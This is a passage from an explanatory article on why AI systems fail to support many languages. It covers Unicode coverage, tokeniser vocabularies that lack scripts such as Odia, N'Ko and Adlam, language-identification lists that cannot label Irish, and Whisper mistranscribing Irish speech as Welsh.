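# Languages that AI models do not support, and what this means for deployment

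## What it means for a language to be unsupported

A language is unsupported in an AI system when some necessary part of the system cannot take it in, recognise it or produce it at all, a failure called a *support gap*. This differs from poor performance, where the system can handle the language but does so badly. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) finds that most major language models underperform in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech to train on, and gives Swahili and Burmese as examples. A Swahili speaker may get worse answers to a question than an English speaker, whereas a speaker of an unsupported language may get fluent text that has nothing to do with the question.

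More data or a better prompt can often improve a poor result, but a gap remains until someone builds or replaces the missing part. People can overlook a gap for a long time because many systems fail silently. In a *silent failure*, the system returns ordinary-looking output where one might expect an error message.

### Languages, scripts and characters

A language is a system of words and grammar that a community shares. A script is a set of written signs, such as the Latin, Ethiopic or Odia script. Many languages can share one script, as English, Irish and Swahili share the Latin script, and one language can use several scripts. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system that Meta built for more than 1,600 languages. The paper typically counts pairs of language and script codes, so Mandarin in traditional characters and Mandarin in simplified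 characters are two entries. A system can therefore support a language in one script and fail in another.

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode is the international standard that assigns each character the same number on every device. Constable (2026), who chairs its technical committee, says it underlies text on billions of devices. Version 18.0 of the standard, announced on 16 September, brought the total to 172,808 characters (Unicode Consortium blog, 2026). People also need a keyboard to enter these characters and a font to display them.

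Unicode is still adding scripts for living languages. The Unicode Consortium (2025) added four scripts in version 17.0, released in September 2025. One was Beria Erfe, which is used to write Zaghawa, a language of Chad and Sudan, according to *Unicode 17.0 Released*, a post on a font-software forum. Before then, the script had no standard digital form, so models had no standard text in it to learn from.

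### Tokens and training data

In most large language models, a tokeniser first splits text into units called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary that developers usually derive from a sample of text before training starts. Alastruey and colleagues used a vocabulary of 256,000 entries. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a rarer language tends to break into many. If the sample contained almost no text in some script, the vocabulary may have no entries for it, and the tokeniser then falls back on raw bytes or a placeholder.

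A model learns by predicting tokens across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Usually nobody sets out to teach it Irish, and it learns what it can from whatever Irish the data contains. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) calls the outcome "incidental multilingualism", an ability in many languages that arises as a side effect of other decisions. Languages are unevenly represented on the web. In mid-August 2026, 49.5% of websites whose language was known were in English, and 6.0% were in Spanish, the next most common language (W3Techs, *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*).

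How much text is enough depends on the task. For translation, Alastruey and colleagues plotted quality against the number of parallel documents, mostly single sentences paired with a translation. Quality shifted clearly above a million documents and also changed near 40,000, roughly a Bible plus one other source. These thresholds come from one family of models and one task, so they are only a guide to scale.

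### One message through a deployed system

Suppose a mother in eastern Chad wants to ask a clinic's chatbot, in Zaghawa, whether she can give her child a second dose of a medicine. A chatbot like this is a chain of components, often from different suppliers, and each component supports its own set of languages.

To type a question to an AI model in her own language, a user needs a keyboard layout and a script whose characters have Unicode numbers. Without these, she can send a photograph of handwriting or spell the words in another script, but she cannot send text in her own. Whether her phone offers the language depends partly on a second Unicode project, a collection of date formats, plural rules, sorting orders and translated names. According to the Unicode Consortium's blog, the project's release of 22 October 2026 covers 100 locales (a locale is a language with its regional conventions)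 well enough for a full interface. Another 12 reach a middle level, and 73 have the basics needed to appear in a phone's language menu.

If she speaks instead, a speech recogniser has to turn the sound into text. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a February 2026 Stanford white paper by Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's Whisper covers about 100 languages and Meta's MMS more than 1,000. A recogniser that does not support Zaghawa may still produce a transcript, made of words from some other language.

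The next component is language identification, software that labels a message's language so that the system can route it. It usually chooses from a fixed list. Pava and colleagues report that the open-source identifier GlotLID-M has 1,665 languages on its list. If a language is missing from the list, every available label is wrong, and the later components act on a wrong label.

A language can also lack support in the tokeniser. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) examined a model whose vocabulary had no tokens for five of eleven Indic scripts. If a tokeniser replaces such text with a placeholder, the text is lost before it reaches the model. Encoding it as bytes preserves the text but makes the input longer, and support then depends on what the model can do with those bytes.

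A language is unsupported in a model when training left no usable link between the language's tokens and any meaning. The model can still generate a reply, because it can generate the next token without linking the previous ones to a meaning.

Many products also run a safety filter, a separate classifier that screens messages and replies for abuse or dangerous advice. If the filter does not support Zaghawa, its score for a Zaghawa message is unrelated to the message's meaning, so it may let a threat through or block a harmless question. This can happen even when the model itself handles the language well. Pava and colleagues point out that people whose languages lack moderation tools are more exposed to harassment and misinformation than speakers of well-resourced languages.

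Her device then needs a font with the language's characters to display the reply, or the screen will show empty boxes. A spoken reply needs a synthetic voice in that language.

Which of these parts are needed depends on the use. A clinic that takes only typed questions does not need a speech recogniser. For a patient who cannot read, a missing recogniser or voice is a support gap, even if the language model writes her language well.

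Most of this chain does not work for languages with no standard written form, because the text components have nothing to process. Some newer systems skip text. Pava and colleagues cite one that Meta built in 2022, which translates spoken Hokkien into spoken English without written Hokkien. They also stress that a community may decide against creating a script for its language, so the lack of one is not always a problem to fix.

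Signed languages, such as American Sign Language, are even further from being supported. They have their own vocabulary and grammar, which signers express with the hands, face and body, and none has a written form in wide everyday use. A system that accepts only text and sound cannot process them. English captions do not solve this, because English is a different language and, for many deaf people, a second one.

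### Telling a gap from poor performance

A language has a support gap when a system's output is no better than it would be if the system had not received the input, or when the system cannot produce output in the language at all. Results in a supported language can also be poor, but the output still depends on what the user said, and developers can measure its quality and improve it.

A simple experiment can test whether a system responds to the content of messages in a language. A tester collects messages in the language, records the system's reply to each, and scores how well each reply fits its message. The tester then shuffles the replies so that every message is paired with a reply to a different one, and scores them again. If the true pairs score higher on average than the shuffled pairs by more than chance would explain, the system is responding to content, even if its scores are low.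 If the two averages are about equal, the replies fit their messages no better than replies produced without any input.

The comparison with *B* is needed because a system that understands nothing of a language rarely scores zero. Random guessing gets 25% on a test with four options. ChrF++, a common translation metric, measures how many sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference version, and even unrelated sentences in the same alphabet will share some. On one of the test sets of Alastruey and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 8B model scored 52.7 when translating from English into the best-resourced languages and 8.2 into those with almost no data. Because of this overlap, the score of 8.2 may reflect no ability at all.

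A model with no ability in Zaghawa can still write a sensible paragraph about paracetamol if the mother's question contains the word "paracetamol". Good test messages therefore use the same names, numbers and loanwords but ask different things, such as whether to give a second dose or what to do when the child has vomited the first. A reply that only greets the user in the right language gets no credit in the experiment, because it fits every message equally well.

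The first test of a system's output is whether it can write or speak the language at all. Speakers of the language are the best judges, but language identification software is a cheaper substitute where it covers the language.

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey et al.) ran the largest test of this kind, translating English Bible text into 1,560 languages and ranking the results. For every baseline model, including general chat models and specialised translators, quality fell to a near-random level after about 300 to 400 languages. Meta's new models stayed above that level for about 1,200. By the test above, the baselines had an output gap in well over a thousand languages. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers did not tune their prompts to make sure that each baseline had identified the target language. The Bible text also favours Meta's models, which were trained on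 other parts of it. Scoring above random is also a low bar, because none of the automatic scores can show whether a sentence in a little-documented language is grammatical.

Translation into English shows what poor performance looks like. Alastruey and colleagues called a translation "passable" if it conveys the core meaning of a sentence in most cases, and used an automatic score to estimate how many of 1,560 languages reach that threshold. Their best model reached it in 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB-200, Meta's earlier system. They report non-trivial results for about 1,600 languages. So in roughly 1,100 languages, the English output is related to the source text but usually fails to convey its core meaning, and a clinic could not use it. But support for these languages is a matter of degree and can improve, as the near doubling from 221 to 440 shows.

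### Where the line blurs

The line between supported and unsupported languages is hard to draw, partly because models can be exposed to a language by accident. Web text contains small amounts of many languages, and developers do not always know which. Alastruey and colleagues found that some of their own data was mislabeled, such as text in a regional variety of Arabic filed under the general code for Arabic. A model may therefore have been trained on a language that is missing from its list of training languages.

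Being closely related to a well-resourced language matters at least as much. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of Mirandese and Asturian, small relatives of Portuguese and Spanish. A model that is strong in Portuguese and Spanish might follow an instruction in Mirandese but be unable to write decent Mirandese. They did not measure this, but data in *Omnilingual MT* are consistent with it. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel documents translated about as well as languages with plenty, and on inspection the researchers suspected that these were close relatives of well-resourced ones. More rarely, languages with over a million documents translated badly. Poor or narrow data might explain this, as might a rare script that the tokeniser represents badly.

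A model's ability to handle a script is an unreliable sign that it supports the language. Text in Latin letters always gets tokens, so nothing visibly breaks even when the model has learned none of the language's words. A model can also manipulate the characters of a script well when it hardly knows the language. *EXECUTE* (2025), a benchmark of tasks on the characters and words of a text, included Tamazight and Santali, whose scripts reach the model only as bytes and which it had probably seen rarely if ever in training. Llama's results on them were near perfect. Manipulating the letters of a Santali sentence evidently doesn't require knowing Santali, so a deployer who used such a task to check language support would draw the wrong conclusion.

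A model may also be able to read a language but not write it. One of Meta's new models can translate from almost any language, but into only about 250. Some older translation models accept only a fixed set of target-language codes. When a language had no code, Alastruey and colleagues used the code of its nearest relative or, failing that, of a geographical neighbour, so the model was asked for a different language from the one being tested.

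For these reasons, saying that a model "supports" a language means almost nothing without specifying a task and a direction. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish the languages a model names when asked, the languages in which it produces text that software identifies correctly, and the languages in which it does real tasks reliably. A deployer mostly needs two terms. *Declared support* is the set of languages that a provider lists or that a model names when asked. *Observed support* is the set of languages in which a model does a given task to a stated standard when tested.

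### How many languages are affected

Nobody knows exactly how many languages there are, because linguists have no single way of deciding where one ends and the next begins. Linguasphere makes this point and cites the catalogue Ethnologue's current estimate of 7,159 languages in use.

Pava and colleagues class more than 6,000 of the world's living languages as digitally disadvantaged, meaning that mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications do not fully support them. Their scale, adapted from Ethnologue, covers 7,829 languages. Of these, 3,996 show no sign of digital support, 3,304 have some content or encoding tools, and only 33 have everything up to virtual assistants. Digital disadvantage refers to a lack of tools, which does not always accompany a shortage of data. Mongolian has sizeable text collections but incomplete script encoding, while Welsh has modest collections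 but solid tools funded by its government.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted what developers had posted on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets. Of 6,003 languages, 2,171 had no model at all. The number without a working model must be higher, since some of the posted models may not work. Speaker numbers explain only part of the pattern. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

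Wealth explains some of the remaining differences between languages. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, compared the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of the addresses. Languages of poorer countries, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers, have fewer addresses than their number of speakers would suggest.

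Counts of unsupported languages exaggerate the number of people cut off. Alastruey and colleagues quote an Ethnologue estimate that 88% of the world's population speak one of the 200 most used languages as a first or second language. About a billion people do not. For many of the others, the supported language is their second, and they may not choose to describe a symptom in it.

Much of the research still sorts languages by a scheme that predates the current generation of models. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) placed 2,485 languages in six classes by how many Wikipedia pages each had and how many labelled datasets two large catalogues held for it.

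| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Irish, Zulu |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

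Later work widened the measure. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) also considered whether the multilingual models of the time and platforms such as Facebook included a language. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) found that at least three quarters of the class 0 languages had nothing on Hugging Face.

A language's class describes the data that existed in 2020, so it cannot establish whether a particular model supports that language now. Joshi and colleagues thought that bringing class 0 languages into the digital world would be a monumental and "probably impossible" effort. Classes 1 to 5 contain 294 languages in total, but one system already writes about 1,200 at better than chance. For most of the additional languages, nobody has shown that it does more than beat chance.

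## Odia and Kannada: a tokeniser with no vocabulary for the script

Odia and Kannada are the official languages of the Indian states of Odisha and Karnataka, and each has tens of millions of speakers. Each has its own script, which Unicode has included since its first version in 1991, so people can type and display both languages on ordinary phones. But some language models use tokenisers with no entries for Odia characters, and at least one tokeniser has almost none for Kannada.

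### How a script drops out of a vocabulary

Most developers build a vocabulary with a method called byte-pair encoding, which Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, explains for Indian scripts. It works like this:

1. The developer collects a sample of text and stores it as bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to encode characters. These 256 values are the first entries in the vocabulary.
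2. A program counts every pair of neighbouring units in the sample and adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new unit. In English text, "t" and "h" would merge early.
3. The program replaces that pair with the new unit throughout the sample and counts again. Now "th" and "e" can merge into "the".
4. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size that the developer chose in advance, such as 131,072 entries.

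An English letter takes up one byte, so every letter is in the vocabulary from the start and all the merges build longer pieces. An Odia character takes up three bytes, so the program needs two merges to build one character, and those merges compete with every other pair in the sample. If the last pair added to the vocabulary occurred 5,000 times and the most common Odia pair occurred 4,000 times, the finished vocabulary contains no Odia, even though the sample included some.

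Some tokenisers start from whole characters instead of bytes. The developer sets the share of the sample's characters that the vocabulary must cover, often 99.95%, and the program leaves out the rarest characters. If Odia makes up less than 0.05% of the sample, the program may leave out all of its characters.

*BHARATI* (2026) shows how the training sample affects a tokeniser for Indian languages. It compares three versions trained with the same settings and the same vocabulary size of 32,000 entries. The first version's sample had no Tamil, and the tokeniser produced about 16 byte tokens per Tamil word. Adding Tamil text to the second version's sample fixed this, but Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam still came out as bytes. The third version's sample included those three as well, and they got entries of their own without a larger vocabulary.

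### One Odia word, two outcomes

The Odia word for "language" is ଭାଷା (*bhasha*). Its four characters are a consonant, a vowel sign, another consonant and the same vowel sign again. Each character takes three bytes, so the word takes twelve, written in hexadecimal as E0 AC AD, E0 AC BE, E0 AC B7, E0 AC BE.

A tokeniser with *byte fallback* that lacks these characters outputs the twelve bytes as twelve tokens. A program can turn the bytes back into the same four characters, so the word isn't lost. But a single byte carries very little information. The byte E0, for example, begins every character in both Odia and Kannada. The model has to learn what long sequences of these bytes mean, whereas an English word might be a single token.

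Other tokenisers replace each whole word they cannot represent with the same placeholder, called an *unknown token* (UNK). Every six-word Odia sentence therefore becomes the same sequence of six UNKs.

Shravan's example sentence, "Odia is the official language of Odisha state", has 31 Odia characters when written in Odia. Tekken, a tokeniser from the French company Mistral, has no Odia entries in its vocabulary and uses 99 tokens for the sentence, 93 for the Odia characters and six for the spaces and closing mark. Shravan's tokeniser has the same total number of entries, but 725 are Odia, and it uses 21 tokens.

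### Three tokenisers on eleven scripts

In *Efficiency Measured in English*, Anna Pramod compared both kinds of tokeniser on the same text, 400 sentences in each of eleven scripts. Nine are Indic, and the other two are Latin and Perso-Arabic. The sentences come from a collection of short texts labelled for sentiment, which appears to be one set machine-translated into each language.

The first tokeniser belongs to TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters. This tokeniser has 32,000 entries inherited from Meta's Llama 2 and uses byte fallback. The second belongs to mBERT, an older Google model trained on 104 languages, and uses unknown tokens. The third has 197,000 entries and belongs to MuRIL, which Google built for Indian languages. Pramod's main measure was *fertility*, the average number of tokens per word.

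| Script | Characters in TinyLlama's vocabulary | TinyLlama: tokens per word | TinyLlama: tokens that are raw bytes | mBERT: tokens per word | MuRIL: tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 50% | 1.34 | 0.0% | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Perso-Arabic | 20% | 4.84 | 9.8% | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Devanagari | 30% | 6.67 | 9.6% | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| Bengali | 24% | 9.59 | 40.3% | 3.74 | 1.45 |
| Tamil | 26% | 11.32 | 19.7% | 3.87 | 1.69 |
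| Gurmukhi | 5% | 11.57 | 81.7% | 2.73 | 1.34 |
| Malayalam | 28% | 11.79 | 18.1% | 5.22 | 2.26 |
| Gujarati | 1% | 15.42 | 89.3% | 3.53 | 1.50 |
| Odia | 0% | 18.02 | 93.6% | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| Telugu | 1% | 21.04 | 91.2% | 3.85 | 2.02 |
| Kannada | 2% | 22.60 | 89.4% | 4.32 | 1.75 |

The first column of figures gives the share of a script's Unicode characters that have their own entry. Latin reaches only 50% because Unicode includes many accented and historical letters that ordinary text never uses.

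TinyLlama's vocabulary has none of Odia's characters. Raw bytes make up 93.6% of the tokens it produces for Odia, and the rest are spaces, digits and common punctuation. Pramod also confirmed this by comparing fertility with the average number of bytes per word, which should be equal if a vocabulary contains nothing of a script. The Odia sentences averaged 18.1 bytes per word, and their measured fertility was 18.02. For Telugu, Gujarati, Kannada and Gurmukhi, fertility was 85% to 95% of the average number of bytes per word.

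Kannada has a higher fertility than Odia, even though TinyLlama has a few Kannada characters, because Kannada words are longer. Kannada's ceiling is about 25 bytes per word, or roughly eight characters, compared with six characters for Odia. The problem is milder for Tamil and Malayalam. Less than a fifth of their tokens are bytes, but they still need more than eleven tokens per word. Presumably the vocabulary has their common characters but few longer pieces, so the tokeniser splits most words into single characters.

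Speaker numbers do not explain which scripts are in a tokeniser's vocabulary. Telugu has more speakers than Malayalam, but TinyLlama's vocabulary includes only 1% of Telugu's characters, compared with 28% of Malayalam's. Pramod attributes the difference to how much text each script has on the web.

Odia was not among mBERT's 104 training languages, and mBERT's vocabulary has no Odia characters. The tokeniser therefore replaced nearly every Odia word with a single unknown token, and these made up 87.9% of its output. This is why mBERT averaged only 1.10 tokens per word for Odia, its lowest figure for any script, including Latin. MuRIL used more tokens for Odia, 1.59 per word, but lost none of the text. Across all eleven scripts, it used 1.23 to 2.26 tokens per word and produced no unknown tokens or raw bytes.

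### What it costs the user

A model's *context window* is the fixed number of tokens it can handle at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the reply. The number of words that fit is the size of the window divided by the fertility. TinyLlama's window is 2,048 tokens, so it holds 2,048 ÷ 1.34 = 1,528 words of English, but only 2,048 ÷ 22.60 = 91 words of Kannada or 114 words of Odia.

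A real product has even less room, because its instructions also use tokens. Suppose a clinic gives the model 500 words of instructions in English. These take up 670 tokens and leave 1,378, or about 61 Kannada words, for the patient's question and the model's answer together. If the clinic translated its instructions into Kannada, they would not fit.

Counting words exaggerates the difference somewhat. Kannada often expresses with an ending what English expresses with a separate word, so 91 Kannada words carry more meaning than 91 English ones. A fairer comparison uses the same document in each language. *GlotScript* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2023) reports token counts for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights using the original GPT-4's tokeniser. The English text came to 1,983 tokens and the Sinhala text to 20,071, about ten times as many. OpenAI has since changed its tokeniser, so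 the figure is out of date, but it shows that the penalty was still large when the content was the same.

Commercial providers usually charge by the token, and a model generates its reply one token at a time. A user whose language needs ten times as many tokens therefore pays about ten times as much for the same message and waits about ten times as long for an equivalent reply.

### Why the usual checks miss it

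Developers commonly look for tokeniser problems by calculating the UNK rate, the share of tokens marked as unknown. With byte fallback, this rate is always zero because the tokeniser has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes and can encode any text. TinyLlama's UNK rate was 0.0% for all eleven scripts, including the one it turns almost entirely into bytes. Training also runs normally, with nothing unusual in the logs.

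Low fertility normally means that a tokeniser has entries for whole words, but a tokeniser that replaces each word with one placeholder also scores close to 1. A developer who chose the Odia tokeniser with the lowest fertility in the table would choose mBERT, the only one of the three that replaces the words with placeholders.

Pramod therefore recommends always reporting the share of unknown tokens and raw bytes alongside fertility. A tester can also encode a text, decode it and compare the result with the original. This reveals unknown tokens, which don't decode to the original text, but not byte fallback, which does. To detect byte fallback, the tester can count tokens per character. About three tokens for every Odia character means that the tokeniser is using bytes. This count also works for a model whose vocabulary is secret, as long as the provider offers a way to count tokens. Pramod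 estimates that these checks take about five minutes on a laptop.

Products have gone live without such checks. In *Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too*, Ebrahimi and Church (2024) looked at Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers that showed one-sentence summaries written by an English-only model. The summary of a Japanese paper about ants and aphids in a citrus orchard described a five-year-old boy with encephalitis. The summary was fluent, and a reader who knew no Japanese could have suspected an error only from the paper's title.

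They also tested SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers and used in several tools for comparing papers. About 93% of its tokens for Chinese abstracts were unknown, compared with 0.06% for a multilingual model. They did not check how the summary model tokenised Japanese, so unknown tokens may not have caused the encephalitis summary. A model can also write nonsense when it receives text as bytes it has never learned to interpret.

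### Newer and larger models

TinyLlama and mBERT are small or old, and large models from the last two years do much better on Kannada. The table shows some of Shravan's measurements of tokens per word on FLORES-200, a set of sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages.

| Tokeniser | Entries | English | Kannada | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 262,000 | 1.24 | 2.56 | 1.97 |
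| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 1.24 | 3.26 | 4.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200,000 | 1.22 | 3.30 | 6.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 129,000 | 1.23 | 6.21 | 7.61 |
| Mistral Nemo (Tekken) | 131,000 | 1.27 | 3.83 | 18.18 |

Kannada now takes about three times as many tokens per word as English in most of these, compared with seventeen times as many in TinyLlama. Odia has improved less. Tekken needs slightly more tokens per Odia word than TinyLlama did, and Meta's Llama 3.1 needs almost as many as Tekken, at 16.78. So a tokeniser can be adequate for one Indian script and have no vocabulary for another, and a claim that a model covers "Indian languages" does not establish that it covers Odia.

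Developers who reuse another model's tokeniser also inherit its gaps. Sarvam-m, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, has the same vocabulary as Tekken apart from some special tokens, so it has no Odia entries either. The company's later model, Sarvam-30B, has a different vocabulary, and its tokeniser handles Odia better than any other in Shravan's comparison.

A tokeniser's vocabulary has limited space, so entries for one script leave less room for others. Shravan started from the tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and, to make room in a smaller vocabulary, removed 38,345 entries for nine scripts, including Chinese, Arabic, Cyrillic and Sinhala, which is used in Sri Lanka. OpenAI's tokeniser had 15,872 entries for Chinese characters but only 289 for Sinhala. Shravan's tokeniser reduces Odia's disadvantage but leaves Sinhala with no entries.

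### Ethiopic, N'Ko and Adlam

Several African scripts are in the position that Kannada was in with TinyLlama. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) counts 23 scripts in active use in Africa and finds, based on documentation and published papers, that language models cover three of them: Latin, Arabic and Ethiopic (also called Ge'ez). Documentation is a weak guide, though, because several large developers do not clearly list the languages their models support, and a script documented as covered can still have very few entries in the tokeniser's vocabulary.

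*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured tokens per word for 20 African languages and eleven tokenisers. With the GPT-5 tokeniser, English took 1.22 tokens per word. African languages in Latin script mostly took about two, while Amharic and Tigrinya, which are written in Ethiopic script, took 8.97 and 8.27. N'Ko, an alphabet for the Manding languages of West Africa, took 10.86. Bambara, one of those languages, took only 2.41 in Latin letters, so most of the extra tokens come from the script rather than the language.

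A developer working with Ethiopic can avoid most of the extra tokens by choosing a different model. Amharic took 11.90 tokens per word with Llama 3.1, 3.74 with Llama 4 and 3.04 with Google's Gemma 4. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 entries and trained on ten times as much multilingual text.

A larger vocabulary does not help with a script, such as N'Ko, unless some of the entries cover it. Gemma 4 has 262,000 entries, the most of any tokeniser in the comparison, but its N'Ko fertility is still 8.7 times its English fertility. Ten of the eleven tokenisers fall between 8.6 and 8.9 times. The exception is Alibaba's Qwen 3, at 6.0 times with only 152,000 entries, which probably has tokens for some N'Ko characters.

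An assistant that handles a million queries a month, each with a thousand words of input and a thousand of output, would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic at the GPT-5 prices Somide used. These figures assume the same number of words in both languages. Amharic tends to need fewer words than English for the same content, so the real difference is probably smaller.

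The context window is less of a limit in these models than in TinyLlama. A window of 128,000 tokens still holds about 14,000 words of Amharic or 12,000 of N'Ko. That is plenty for a question to a clinic, but may not be enough for a service that adds long reference documents to every question. A missing script can therefore rule out ordinary use of a small model that runs on a phone, but with a large model it mostly makes the service slower and more expensive.

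Somide did not measure Adlam, a script that two teenagers in Guinea invented in the 1980s to write Fulani. Unicode added it in 2016. Fulani has around 40 million speakers across West Africa, but that figure is not the number of Adlam users. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, tested Adlam with four tokenisers, from OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba and Microsoft. All four broke it into bytes, and it needed 20.9 times as many tokens per character as English. Part of the reason is that an Adlam letter takes up four bytes, compared with three for an Odia character and two for an N'Ko letter, so splitting text into bytes produces the most tokens per letter for Adlam.

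Of the 158 scripts that Fukui classes as living, 44 have no Unicode characters. Another nine have them but fall back to bytes in all four tokenisers. Nine is probably an undercount, because Fukui counted a script as falling back to bytes only if every tokeniser used more than 3.5 tokens per character. N'Ko letters are two bytes each, so the script can stay below that limit even when a tokeniser has no entries for it. This may be why Fukui lists N'Ko as a script that tokenisers recognise, which conflicts with Somide's results.

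Both studies date from the first half of 2026 and leave out some of the most widely used models. Anthropic and Google do not publish the vocabularies of Claude and Gemini, so Somide excluded both models from the results. Users of Amharic or N'Ko can count tokens for those models but cannot check which characters have entries in the vocabulary.

### Whether a model can learn from bytes

None of the tokeniser figures show how well a model does a task. Pramod measured only tokenisers and says the effect on accuracy is a separate question. The study sorted sentences by script, not language, so its Devanagari figures mix Hindi, Marathi and Nepali. Pramod concludes that vocabulary, not size, holds these models back, since MuRIL has a fifth of TinyLlama's parameters. This is true of fertility by definition, because fertility depends only on the tokeniser, but it has yet to be shown for usefulness.

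Further training cannot make up for unknown tokens unless the tokeniser changes. With byte fallback, a model may learn to use the bytes if it sees enough text in the script. Kargaran and colleagues note that the original GPT-4 could translate between English and Sinhala, despite needing ten times the tokens.

*Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports similar evidence from earlier models. The supposedly English datasets used to train BERT, RoBERTa and T5 all contained small amounts of text in other languages, less than 1% of the total, and the models learned from it. RoBERTa, whose tokeniser works on bytes and never produces unknown tokens, did better in other languages than BERT and T5, whose tokenisers often produce them for non-Latin scripts.

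RoBERTa's results also correlated with the amount of its training text in each language. BERT's did so only weakly, as one would expect if its tokeniser had discarded much of the text. The comparison is confounded, however, because other languages made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's training text and 0.22% of T5's.

Low scores in a rare script do not prove that the tokeniser is to blame. *SEA-BED* (Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat et al., 2025) tested models that convert text into numbers for search and classification. One model, GritLM-7B, averaged 80 out of 100 in Indonesian and 30 in Lao, which has its own script. *SEA-BED* attributes the weak results mainly to scarce, poor-quality training data. The two causes are hard to separate because a script that is rare in the tokeniser's sample is usually rare in the training data too. Separating them would require training the same model twice on the same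 text, once with vocabulary entries for the script and once without. One remedy is to add entries to a finished model, but this also requires further training.

Somide came closest to a direct test for current scripts and models, comparing how many tokens GPT-4o, a 2024 model, needs for 15 African languages with its published scores in them. There was no significant relationship. Amharic needed by far the most tokens, 7.4 times as many as English, and had an average score of 59%. Wolof, which was in Latin script, needed only 1.5 times as many as English and scored 37%. This suggests that the amount of training text mattered more than the tokeniser. But Amharic was the only one of the 15 with a non-Latin script, and there were no scores for Tigrinya or N'Ko, so Amharic is the only evidence here for scripts that a tokeniser barely covers.

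## Irish and Louisiana Creole: systems that must choose a language they know

Irish and Louisiana Creole both use the Latin alphabet, so they avoid the tokeniser gaps that affect Odia and N'Ko. Some systems still do not support them, because the language identification software in those systems has no label for either language and has to label the text as another language.

### Choosing from a fixed list

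Many text detectors use fastText, an open-source classifier. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, explain that it represents a text by its words and short sequences of letters. A final layer then gives a score to each language on a fixed list, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

P(language i | text) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

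Here zᵢ is the score of language i, and n is the number of languages on the list. The exponential function exp makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the listed languages' probabilities add up to 1. A language that is not on the list has no term in the formula, so its probability is zero for every text.

A language detector can easily give most of the probability to one of its listed languages, even when the text is in none of them. Suppose a detector lists only French, Haitian Creole and Bambara, and gives a text in a fourth language the scores −9, −12 and −13, respectively. Softmax converts these scores into a probability of 94% for French. Scores of 9, 6 and 5 would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A probability of 94% therefore means that French fits much better than the other two languages, though it may still fit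 badly.

Speech recognisers often contain a similar step. OpenAI's Whisper outputs a label for one of its roughly 100 languages and then writes the transcript. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, showed that the label and the transcript both depend on an internal estimate of the language. They found the part of Whisper's internal activity that encodes this estimate and, for recordings in one language, replaced it with values typical of another. This raised the probability of the second language's label by 0.20 and moved the transcripts towards that language. Editing a random part of the same size had neither effect.

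Whisper is four years old but still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large-v3 version, eight times as many as for the nearest open rival. Many languages, including Irish, are missing from Whisper's list. Fernandes and Choudhary (2026), in *Anuvani-LID*, found that Whisper has labels for only 15 of 23 languages (the 22 listed in India's constitution, plus English).

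### Irish speech

Raj and Conway (2026) compared 12 speech recognisers on Irish in April 2026 in *BlasBench*. They used two public test sets of sentences read aloud: 874 volunteer recordings from Common Voice and 842 professional recordings from FLEURS. They also wrote a program that preserves Irish spelling when it compares transcripts, because standard tools may strip accents and treat *fear* (man) and *féar* (grass) as the same word.

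Their main measure was *word error rate* (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words in the transcript, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words the person spoke. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of added words.

In one recording, a volunteer reads the greeting *dia dhaoibh tráthnóna*, roughly "good afternoon, everyone". Whisper large-v3 transcribed it as *diolch yn fawr iawn am wylior fideo*, which is Welsh for "thank you very much for watching the video". None of the seven Welsh words matches any of the three Irish ones, so the transcript has three wrong words and four added ones:

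WER = (3 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 233%

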